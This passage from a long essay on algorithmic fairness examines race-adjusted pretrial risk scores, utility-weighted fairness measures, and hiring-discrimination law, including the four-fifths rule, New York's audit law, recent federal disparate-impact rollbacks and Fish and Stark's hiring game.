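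If that claim is right, a court that uses risk scores should lower Black defendants' scores or, equivalently, raise the threshold for detaining them. Zhang would give a Black defendant a slightly lower score than a white defendant with the same number of prior arrests. She would do this even if the arrest records were perfect, since she is not trying to equalise any error rate or correct for biased policing. Even if a court could foresee every crime, she would have it release some Black defendants who were going to commit minor crimes.

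### What the adjustment costs

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Black defendants, a model flags 500, and the court detains all 500. If the court released all 1,000, police would rearrest 500, including 300 of the flagged defendants. The court lowers the group's scores just enough to release the 100 flagged defendants with the lowest scores, and police rearrest 55 of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
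| Flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 245 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 155 |
| People with the outcome whom the model misses | 200 | 255 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% |

Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, because the court corrects 45 mistakes and makes 55 new ones. It would have risen if police had rearrested fewer than half of the 100 people. The change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the tradeoff between the freedom of 100 people who have not been to trial and 55 rearrests.

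One of Zhang's replies to the worry about crime is that detention also causes crime, only later. Green cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) in which detention reduced crime in the short term and increased it in the long term, with no net effect. The study compared defendants who happened to be assigned strict or lenient judges, so it mainly concerns people whom some judges would release and others would detain. Zhang would release roughly these people, which makes the reply strong. The 55 rearrests in the example could considerably overstate the lasting effect on crime.

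Another reply is that most of the added offences would be minor, such as shoplifting and drug use. Zhang notes that only 1 percent of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C. were rearrested for violence. This is weaker evidence because the courts there chose whom to release, whereas Zhang's adjustment would free people a model had flagged. In Broward County, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants for a violent offence, though over a longer period (two years).

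She leaves the exact balance between fairness and public safety to local democratic decisions, but her theory sets one limit, which she does not quantify. Because safety is itself a basic capability, relational equality would count against the adjustment if it caused so much crime that residents no longer felt safe.

The limit matters because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel warned, the crimes of released defendants may mostly harm their own communities. Suppose that in their threshold rule detention does 5 units of harm and preventing a crime brings 10 units of benefit, so the threshold is 50 percent. If detention does 20 percent more harm in a heavily jailed neighbourhood, that harm rises to 6 and the threshold to 60 percent, so the court should release someone with a 55 percent risk. But if crime also does 20 percent more harm there, the benefit of preventing it rises to 12, and the threshold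 returns to 50 percent.

So Zhang's argument holds only if the extra harm of detention in these neighbourhoods exceeds the extra harm of crime. This is plausible for shoplifting but much less so for assault. Her argument therefore works best with a score that separates the risk of violence from the risk of any new arrest, so that a court can be lenient about rearrest without ignoring violence.

### The same standard for everyone

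Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the effects of race-specific thresholds in Broward County. Every rule they compared detained 30 percent of defendants. The rule that prevented the most violent crime used a single threshold and detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. Changing the thresholds to equalise these false positive rates raised violent crime by an estimated 7 percent. About 14 percent of the people detained were then low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released.

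These figures do not measure the effects of Zhang's proposal, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed. Each additional release of a Black defendant therefore required the court to detain someone else. Zhang would leave white defendants' scores unchanged and jail fewer people overall. Nobody would be detained to keep the total fixed, but that also means no extra detentions would offset the crimes committed by the people released.

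A white defendant with a 55 percent risk can still object that he stays in jail while a Black defendant with the same risk goes home. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider it an important kind of equality for a court to hold everyone to the same standard. Zhang answers that treating like cases alike is a matter of procedural justice, whereas she is concerned with substantive justice, meaning how the decisions affect people's ability to live as equals.

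This answer is harder for her to give because Anderson also requires that people justify their conduct to one another by principles each can accept. The court would have to tell the white defendant that he must stay in jail because fewer of his neighbours are there. He might accept this if he came from a prosperous suburb, but he would have good reason to reject it if he came from a poor white town where many people were in jail. Zhang allows that her argument may extend to other communities, depending on local incarceration rates. If so, a court could adjust scores by neighbourhood, which would fit the harms to families and local networks better than adjusting by race. This would not address the stigma that attaches to Black people wherever they live.

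The law is another obstacle. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that American courts presume government decisions based explicitly on race are improper and demand a strong justification for them. In 2018 they gave diversity in university admissions as an example of an acceptable justification, but the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. Green thinks an explicitly higher risk threshold for Black defendants would be illegal in many instances. Zhang considers the law on risk scores unclear.

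She also cannot easily rely on the precedent for sex-specific scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a tool that scored men and women differently because this made the predictions more accurate. Zhang's adjustment is meant to apply even where it makes predictions less accurate. An adjustment by neighbourhood would not mention race, but a court could still ask whether race was its purpose.

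Lower scores might also stigmatise the people they help. Green describes what the legal scholar Martha Minow calls the "dilemma of difference": ignoring a group's disadvantages can perpetuate them, but special treatment can mark the group as inferior. If a court openly subtracted points for being Black, some people would conclude that Black defendants were more dangerous than their scores showed, and one serious crime by a released defendant could discredit the whole policy. Zhang could reply that jail already stigmatises Black people and that a reduction in detention is worth some resentment, though which effect is larger is an empirical question.

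Finally, a lower score helps only if the judge acts on it. Zhang assumes, to keep her argument simple, that the algorithm's decision is final, and accepts that a real adjustment would have to account for how local judges behave. Green cites evidence that judges have responded to risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways. A judge who knew that the court had lowered a score could mentally add the points back. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotally that some judges already discount women's scores because they know COMPAS overstates women's risk.

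### Green's change of policy

In one of her own examples, Zhang calls for more than adjusting an algorithm. Los Angeles County uses an algorithm to decide which homeless people get scarce housing. A lottery would give everybody the same chance, but Zhang says it would not achieve relational equality because everyone needs somewhere to live, so the county has to end the shortage. The same reasoning applied to bail leads to something like Green's position.

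Green starts from a distinction between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision. A college that admits students strictly by grades and test scores satisfies it, even if Black applicants went to much worse schools. Substantive equality, as the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and others describe it, requires people to find and dismantle the social hierarchy behind such differences. Green classifies the usual fairness measures as formal because they apply only to the decision itself.

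His main argument for this concerns a perfect predictor. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A perfect model flags exactly those people, so it satisfies error-rate parity, predictive parity and calibration. A court that follows it still jails 500 people from the first group and 200 from the second. Green argues that if the first group's higher rate results from segregation, poor schools and exclusion from work, the court is punishing people for having been put in circumstances that produce crime. The model also makes the difference look like a neutral fact about the defendants.

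Green objects to the combination of an unequal risk and a policy of jailing people for it, and he thinks both can change. A defender of the model can reply that the 500 would have committed real crimes, often against their own neighbours, and that a court cannot ignore those crimes just because the 500 lived in unjust circumstances. But the defender is assuming that jail is the only way to prevent them.

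He turns this into a flowchart with three steps. In the first, reformers ask whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the usual statistical methods are appropriate. If either is yes, they ask in the second step which reforms would reduce the hierarchy. They consider algorithms only in the third step, when they ask whether one could help with those reforms, and they should be prepared to find that it cannot.

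For bail, Green answers yes to both of the first questions, and he proposes two kinds of reform. The "relational response" would weaken the link between race and risk. Green would expand access to education, welfare and affordable housing, which reduces crime, and decriminalise conduct that governments originally made criminal to control minorities. The "structural response" would weaken the link between risk and punishment. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and according to Green they saw no increase in reoffending. Others offer high-risk defendants social and material support instead of jail.

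The earlier example of two groups with false positive rates of 40 and 10 percent shows how the structural response works. If everyone who is flagged spends 30 days in jail, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 12 days in one group and 3 in the other. If the court cuts the stay to 5 days, the averages fall to 2 days and half a day. The false positive rates do not change, so an auditor who looked only at error rates would find no improvement, but the gap in average jail time shrinks from 9 days to 1.5.

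Green takes the structural response from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who describes a decision that controls access to many opportunities as a bottleneck. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to algorithms. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. In Fishkin's view, a severe bottleneck often violates equal opportunity even when there is a good reason for the test people have to pass. Pretrial detention is a good example of a severe bottleneck, because a defendant can lose a job, a home and a strong position in plea bargaining through a single decision. A more accurate score would not remove any of those consequences.

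Algorithms still have a role in Green's plan. Governments have used them to help people get welfare and housing, and several states use them to clear criminal records. Statistical analysis has also helped campaigners show how police stops affected minorities. Green suggests a broader definition of risk that would include the harm detention does to defendants and their communities, which is close to Zhang's view. But Zhang adjusts the score to reflect this harm and keeps the choice between jail and release, while Green wants more options.

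### Does Green define a fair model?

A county that has already decided to buy a risk score might have to choose between one with equal false positive rates and one that is better calibrated. Officials cannot use Green's flowchart to determine which is fairer. Following it leads them to reform bail, with little guidance on what to do with the scores in the meantime.

Even after the reforms, officials still need a definition of fairness for any model they use. Suppose the county replaces jail with a support programme, which lowers the stakes, and uses a model to choose who gets a place. The harmful mistake is now a false negative, because it leaves someone without help. If there are fewer places than people who need them, officials must again decide whether to equalise the groups' false negative rates, give the places to the people at highest risk or use some other rule.

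Green would not accept this as a gap in his theory. He holds that a score can be fair or unfair only as part of a policy, and he explicitly rejects the idea that fairness is a technical attribute of an algorithm. This seems right about the perfect predictor, whose error rates could not reveal the injustice he describes. But it also means his account competes less directly with the statistical definitions than it first appears to. Someone could use his questions to decide whether a court should have a risk score at all, and then use error-rate parity to choose one.

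Green also admits that his questions have no neutral answers. People disagree about which inequalities are unjust and what would prove that a hierarchy exists. He expects many users of the statistical methods to answer no at the first step, even about bail, and to continue as before. He proposes giving disadvantaged communities a significant voice in the answers. A relational egalitarian will consider who has power over the decision to be part of fairness, but giving these communities a voice does not guarantee agreement.

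### Putting the consequences into the measure

A defender of statistical definitions can accept much of what Zhang says and conclude only that the usual measures need better weights, so that a wrongful detention counts for more if it does more harm when the defendant is Black.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, provide a method for this. They define group fairness as a just distribution of utility, a number that represents how good or bad a decision is for the person it concerns. Let d be 1 if the court detains a defendant and 0 if it releases him, and let y be 1 if he would be rearrested after release and 0 if not. His utility is

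u = w₁₁dy + w₁₀d(1 - y) + w₀₁(1 - d)y + w₀₀(1 - d)(1 - y)

Only one of the four terms applies to any defendant. For someone whom the court detains needlessly, d is 1 and y is 0, so his utility is w₁₀. Officials then have to choose which groups to compare, which people within them have an equal claim, and what pattern the distribution should follow. If they want equality among people who would not be rearrested, the requirement is that average utility, E(u), be the same:

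E(u | no outcome, group a) = E(u | no outcome, group b)

When the weights are the same for both groups, this is equivalent to equal false positive rates. The 2023 version of *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* rewrites the other standard measures in the same way and shows that each is equivalent to equal utility only if the relevant weights are the same for every group. Baumann and colleagues mention in a note that the weights could differ, and they cite the economist Amartya Sen's point that the same resources do not give everyone the same capabilities.

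Group-specific weights can represent compounding injustice. In Zhang's example, the false positive rate is 20 percent for both races. If, for illustration, release has a utility of 0 and a needless detention has a utility of -30 for a white defendant and -45 for a Black one, then the average utility among people who would have stayed out of trouble is -6 for white defendants and -9 for Black defendants. The court could make the averages equal by lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to 13.3 percent. With these weights, the statistical method leads to more lenient treatment of Black defendants, which Zhang also recommends.

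The court could also equalise the averages by raising the white false positive rate to 30 percent, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Baumann and colleagues avoid it by allowing patterns other than equality. One is maximin, which selects the rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Another requires only that every group reach some minimum. If maximin were applied to defendants alone, it would release nearly every defendant, since detention nearly always makes the defendant worse off. Officials would have to account for the interests of crime victims separately.

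An example from medicine shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a hospital gives a cancer drug to patients who have more than a 50 percent chance of avoiding serious side effects, and fewer minority patients qualify. Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat more minority patients. But suppose the utility is -0.4 for going untreated, 0 for a cure without side effects, and -0.8 for a cure with side effects. A patient with a 30 percent chance of avoiding side effects then has an expected utility of -0.56 from treatment, so equalizing treatment rates would make such patients worse off.

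Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, address a different problem, which is that a decision can change the outcome. Some people reoffend only if they go to prison. If a model flags such a person and a judge imprisons him, he reoffends, and the flag looks correct. Blandin and Kash therefore consider the people for whom some decision would be good for both them and the decision maker, which here means no prison and no new crime. Among these people, each group should have the same chance of avoiding prison. This fits Zhang's point that detention can cause crime, although a court would have to estimate what each person would have done under a decision it did not make.

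The weights that all of these measures need are hard to estimate. Nobody in this debate has shown that a needless detention is 1.5 times as harmful to a Black defendant, or 1.1 times, and the false positive rate that counts as fair depends on that number. The 2023 version concedes that utilities are hard to define in practice. Zhang's proposal has the same problem, since she says only that scores should be "slightly" lower. Writing the weights down at least makes officials state an assumption they could otherwise leave vague.

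The measures also do not easily capture the harms Zhang emphasises most. Baumann and colleagues count the utility of the people the court judges, but many of the people Zhang is concerned about are children and neighbours who never appear in court. Blandin and Kash's approach is more flexible because it lets one person's benefit depend on decisions about others. In principle, an analyst could include a child whose father is in jail, or let the harm of each detention grow with the number of people already missing from the neighbourhood.

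It is harder to see how a utility could represent domination. Suppose the county satisfies the measure by paying every Black defendant it detains needlessly enough to make the groups' average utilities equal. Defendants still could not challenge their scores, and officials could still jail them without answering to them. Anderson would still object, because she sees justice as "a virtue of agents, not a distributive pattern" (quoted in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, 2021).

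An analyst could add to the formula a penalty for decisions that defendants cannot appeal. The payments would then no longer hide the problem, but the analyst would need a theory like Anderson's to know that the penalty belonged there, and a large enough payment could still outweigh it. Although Hertweck, Heitz and Loi all worked on the utility framework, they accept a version of this point in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). They agree with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh that fairness metrics leave out power structures, and they urge practitioners not to treat a satisfied criterion as proof that a system is just.

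## Hiring: selection-rate rules and what they miss

Since 1978, American employers have had an official threshold for judging when the gap between the rates at which groups pass a selection procedure is too large. American courts have no equivalent for gaps between groups' risk scores. Because the hiring threshold compares selection rates, it is a loose version of demographic parity, and it has become a standard starting point for audits of hiring software.

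### The four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online test for a job, and 50 of the men and 35 of the women pass. Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives

35% / 50% = 0.70

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact" if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate. In this example, at least 40 women would have to pass to meet that threshold.

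The ratio of selection rates does not account for the number of applicants. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women passed, the ratio would be 0.70, but chance would often produce a gap that size. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women passed, the ratio would be 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold, though chance would almost never produce that gap. The guidelines therefore let agencies consider statistical significance as well. This matters more for software, which can screen thousands of people for one employer.

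Comparing pass rates can also hide a large difference in rejections. If 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass a first screen, the ratio is 0.92, yet the screen rejects women five times as often as men. Small gaps also compound across stages, so three screens in a row, each with a ratio of 0.90, produce an overall ratio of 0.73.

A ratio below 0.80 matters because of disparate-impact doctrine, though it does not by itself break the law. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if the employer did not intend to exclude anyone. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. As National Law Review's *The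 EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains, a plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and harm the group less, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

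So the employer in the example may keep its test if the test measures something the job requires. The ratio mainly determines who has to give reasons. This is closer to Anderson's idea that equals owe one another a justification than to demographic parity. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she worries that automated screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. An employer in that position would have trouble with the second step whatever its ratio.

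### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, also uses the ratio of selection rates but does not require employers to justify differences between groups. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The audit covers groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

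The city's law sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the test, although an applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit under Title VII. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The audit is even weaker for tools that produce scores. Auditors count the people in each group who score above the median for the whole sample, even if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scores belong to 15 men and 5 women. The published ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33.

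The law also omits age and disability. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, surveyed 246 people registered with a Danish job portal. Seventy-four said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and they most often suspected age as the cause. These are suspicions from a self-selected group, but a New York audit could not have tested them.

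Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. It is impossible to know how many of the others broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider cannot distinguish a company that publishes nothing because it thinks a human makes the real decision from one that ignores the law.

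City officials did little to check compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The low numbers are therefore better evidence of the law's scope and enforcement than of whether published ratios can change employers' behaviour, which remains largely untested.

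### Two purposes of discrimination law

American lawyers have long disagreed about what discrimination law is for. Some take the anti-classification view, that it forbids employers and officials from sorting people by race, sex and similar traits, whoever benefits. Others think it forbids practices that keep a group in a lower position, even if nobody sorted people by the trait. *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (Owen Fiss, 1976) is an early statement of this second view, called anti-subordination, which has much in common with Anderson's opposition to social hierarchy.

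A résumé screener that has no information about sex but rejects women far more often than men is acceptable on a strict anti-classification view but suspect on an anti-subordination view. If the employer lowers the pass mark for women only, the change is suspect on the first view and acceptable on the second.

*Griggs* shows how a rule about outcomes can serve anti-subordination. Duke Power had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. Since 1955 it had required a high school diploma for hiring into any other department, and it added two aptitude tests when Title VII took effect in 1965. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The company could not show that either requirement related to job performance. A ban on using race would have left the old hierarchy in place, because differences in schooling now kept many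 Black workers out of better-paid departments, as open segregation had. The Court held that employers could not keep neutral practices that "freeze" the effects of earlier discrimination.

Disparate-impact law also has a more modest justification. An employer that cannot explain why it uses a harmful test may be hiding a bias, so the disparity is evidence of intent. Someone who holds the anti-classification view can accept the law on this basis, much as Hellman accepts unequal error ratios as grounds for suspicion.

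Title VII contains elements of both views. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so the employer in the example cannot raise its ratio by setting separate thresholds, as Zhang proposes for bail. It could replace the test or lower the pass mark for everyone. If 60 men and 50 women passed with the lower mark, the ratio would be 0.83.

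It is hard to say whether choosing a neutral test because of its racial effects is itself a racial classification. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been eligible for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who had done well, holding that the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would expose it to disparate-impact liability. New Haven acted after people had taken the exam, when it knew who would lose. If a company compares two equally accurate screening models before using either and picks the one with the smaller disparity, it does not take a result away from any identifiable person. But it has still considered race, and the Court did not settle whether that is always permissible.

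### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Trump's administration has adopted the anti-classification view. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, told federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the EEOC and the Justice Department to drop the disparate-impact theory. In December 2025, the Justice Department also announced that it would remove disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes, as Elletson (2025) reported in *DOJ Scrubs Disparate Impact From Enforcement Regulations*.

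The fullest legal argument came on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The opinion's central complaint, quoted by CBS News, is that the threat of liability pushes employers "to make race-based decisions". An employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.78 can avoid trouble by passing a few more members of one group, but it has to track the racial totals to know how many more to pass.

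That incentive is real, but employers have much less reason to manage the totals if a valid test is a reliable defence. The Office of Legal Counsel weakens the incentive by making the defence very easy. Employers need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related. Plaintiffs must also produce an equally effective alternative in every case, whereas the usual framework requires one only if the employer has already justified its practice.

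This would be a severe burden on applicants rejected by automated screening, who usually do not know what the model measures, let alone how to build one that works equally well. The selection-rate ratio would still be 0.70, but the employer would have little to explain.

The opinion has limited legal force. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that it is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, and that it binds only the EEOC. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. The practical effects have nonetheless been considerable:

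- The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations.
- On July 23, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers give it the demographic make-up of their workforces.
- On October 28, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records in hiring.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its regulatory agenda, as National Law Review described it in July, projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Disparate-impact claims would still be available after rescission because they rest on the statute. But employers would lose an officially approved method of proving that a test is valid,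 and courts would have to decide whether to keep using that method.

The proposal to end demographic reporting could matter more in the long run. The EEOC estimates that the reports cost employers about $273 million a year. But without data on race and sex, nobody can compute a selection ratio, and anyone who suspects that a screener keeps a group in low-paid work loses evidence. A separate proposal would remove the duty to keep records for analysing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

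### Workday, the states and the European Union

A job applicant brought a major American lawsuit over hiring software, so the case does not depend on the EEOC's enforcement priorities. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

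In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed Derek Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination against Workday but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the rejection of candidates to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's screening tools discriminate.

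*Mobley v. Workday* draws attention to the risk of many employers relying on the same model. An applicant whom the model wrongly screens out may have nowhere left to apply, even though each employer's selection-rate ratio looks tolerable, and an audit of one employer cannot reveal this.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using zip codes as a proxy for them. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They also make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant to its defence, so an employer that stops testing because of the federal opinion could weaken its position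 there.

The European Union's AI Act regulates recruitment systems without setting a selection-rate ratio. It classes systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it to allow human oversight. Employers will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system and tell candidates that it is being used. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. This right addresses a relational complaint that Local Law 144 does not, although a clearly explained decision could still be unjust.

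The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed moving the date for recruitment systems to December 2, 2027. A ban on AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes, has applied since February 2025.

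### Measures that preserve past bias

A developer with a general duty to check for bias still has to choose a measure. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that many popular measures are a poor fit for European equality law. They call a measure "bias-preserving" if a model that reproduces its training labels perfectly will always satisfy it. Error-rate parity and predictive parity are both bias-preserving. Demographic parity is "bias-transforming" because a model that perfectly reproduces past decisions can fail it.

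At a hypothetical company, equal numbers of men and women among past applicants could have done the job well, but managers turned away 20 of the capable women. The company trains a model on the managers' decisions, and the model reproduces them exactly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Could do the job well | 50 | 50 |
| Hired by past managers | 50 | 30 |
| Selected by the model | 50 | 30 |
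| Capable people the model rejects | 0% | 40% |
| False negative rate, measured against past decisions | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who treats the past decisions as correct will find no errors for either sex, so the model passes error-rate parity and predictive parity. The problem shows up only in the selection ratio, which is 30/50, or 0.60.

The labels are partly at fault. If the company had measured ability accurately, a test of error-rate parity would have revealed the qualified women it rejected, and employers should not treat old hiring decisions as a record of merit. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell are also concerned that accurate predictions can preserve inequality. Suppose only 30 of the women could do the job well, because the company had long kept women out of the training that men received. Even perfect predictions would then preserve that inequality. This is close to Green's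 argument about the perfect predictor, and it depends on the same view that equality law should reduce unjust disadvantages as well as prevent new ones.

An employer can fairly reply that it needs people who can do the work, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell do not deny this. They want organisations that use a bias-preserving measure to justify the inequality it leaves in place. This burden of justification resembles the one employers bear in disparate-impact law.

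Their preferred alternative is conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones, among people who are similar in some relevant respect. In the table, women are 58 percent of rejected applicants (70 of 120) but 38 percent of accepted ones (30 of 80). An analyst could repeat this comparison among people with the same qualifications.

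The measured disparity then depends largely on what the analyst holds constant. If men received nearly all of the company training, much of the disparity may disappear when the analyst compares only people with the same training. The dispute is over whether that training is a legitimate qualification or a product of the exclusion, which cannot be determined from the formula.

### Fish and Stark's hiring game

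Demographic parity would have exposed the copied bias because the company selected fewer women. But in Fish and Stark's model of a hiring market, a firm can treat a candidate badly without creating any difference between groups.

The game has two main players, a firm that needs a worker and a candidate who needs a job. Each starts at a payoff of -1, because an unmet need is a loss. If they agree, they have a total of 1 to divide. The firm offers a wage w between 0 and 3, and the candidate accepts or refuses. If she accepts,

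candidate's payoff = w - 1

firm's payoff = 2 - w

A wage of 1 lets the candidate break even, and a wage of 1.5 gives each side half. If she refuses, a third player called "the market" determines both sides' outside options, which are the wage she gets elsewhere and the wage the firm pays somebody else. The market represents what other employers and workers would do and has no goal of its own.

Both players know the rules and payoffs, but they can be wrong about the outside options. The firm makes the lowest offer it thinks the candidate will accept, which depends on what it thinks other firms would pay her. Suppose her true outside option is 1.5, but both she and the firm believe it is 0.5. The firm offers 0.5 and she accepts, because she does not expect anything better. She ends up with -0.5 and the firm with 1.5.

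Neither of them learns that they were wrong. They would discover her outside option only if she refused, and she has no reason to. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs have to be correct only about events that actually happen. The more familiar Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about what the other players would do.

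The same game can have different outcomes. In every row below, the candidate's skill, the value of the work and the true outside options (1.5 for each side) are the same.

| What the players believe | What happens | Candidate | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She could get only 0.5 elsewhere | The firm offers 0.5 and she accepts | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| She could get 1.5 elsewhere | The firm offers 1.5 and she accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
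| She could get 1.5 elsewhere | The firm offers 0.5, she refuses and the market pays her 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fish and Stark think the top row is unfair because the firm treats the candidate as less than an equally good candidate about whom people hold different beliefs. If every firm shares the low belief, the market will offer her 0.5, which makes the false belief true. She then cannot get a better offer by learning more or looking harder. Many firms could acquire the same belief by using a shared screening or pay-setting tool.

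They call an equilibrium in any two-player game of this kind "blatantly unfair" to player x if x's payoff is zero or less and another equilibrium gives both players positive payoffs. The top row is blatantly unfair to the candidate because the candidate gets -0.5 there, while both players get positive payoffs in the middle row.

The definition can apply even if the firm's beliefs are correct. If every other employer really would pay the candidate 0.5, paying her 0.5 is still blatantly unfair, because there is another self-confirming equilibrium in which the firm overestimates her options and pays her 1.5. Fish and Stark suggest that the remedy in such a case might be to change market conditions. They do not recommend that firms deceive themselves.

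In the bottom row, the firm makes the same offer of 0.5 as in the top row, but the candidate comes out ahead because she knows she can refuse it. A definition based only on the firm's decision rule must classify both rows the same way. The statistical definitions use that rule and, in some cases, the true outcomes or the candidates' characteristics, but not what the candidates believe about their alternatives.

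### Why the usual definitions allow it

Fish and Stark use an extreme case to show that the usual definitions permit blatant unfairness. The firm offers every candidate a wage of 0, and everyone accepts because they believe no one else would pay more. Each candidate's payoff is -1. Offering everyone 1.5 is also an equilibrium, so the zero-wage arrangement is blatantly unfair to all of them.

A hiring policy under which every group gets the same offers satisfies demographic parity. It also satisfies error-rate parity if equally productive people in different groups get the same offers, as they do here. Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, and this policy treats these candidates identically. Counterfactual fairness holds because changing a candidate's race or sex would not change the offer.

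Sufficiency, the family that includes calibration and predictive parity, requires that people who get the same decision have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Every worker in this game produces the same value, so the condition holds automatically. If candidates differed in productivity, the firm could still satisfy sufficiency while treating some people badly. It could make the bad offer to people at one level of productivity and different offers to the rest, so that each offer corresponded to the same level of productivity in every group.

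Economists usually distinguish two kinds of discrimination, and neither is present here. Taste-based discrimination comes from dislike of a group, but the firm ignores group membership. Statistical discrimination means using a real average difference between groups as a shortcut for judging individuals, but there is no such difference here.

As Fish and Stark acknowledge, the proof is simple, because all these definitions compare people with one another or with versions of themselves who have a different trait.

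### A wrong to a group or a wrong to everyone

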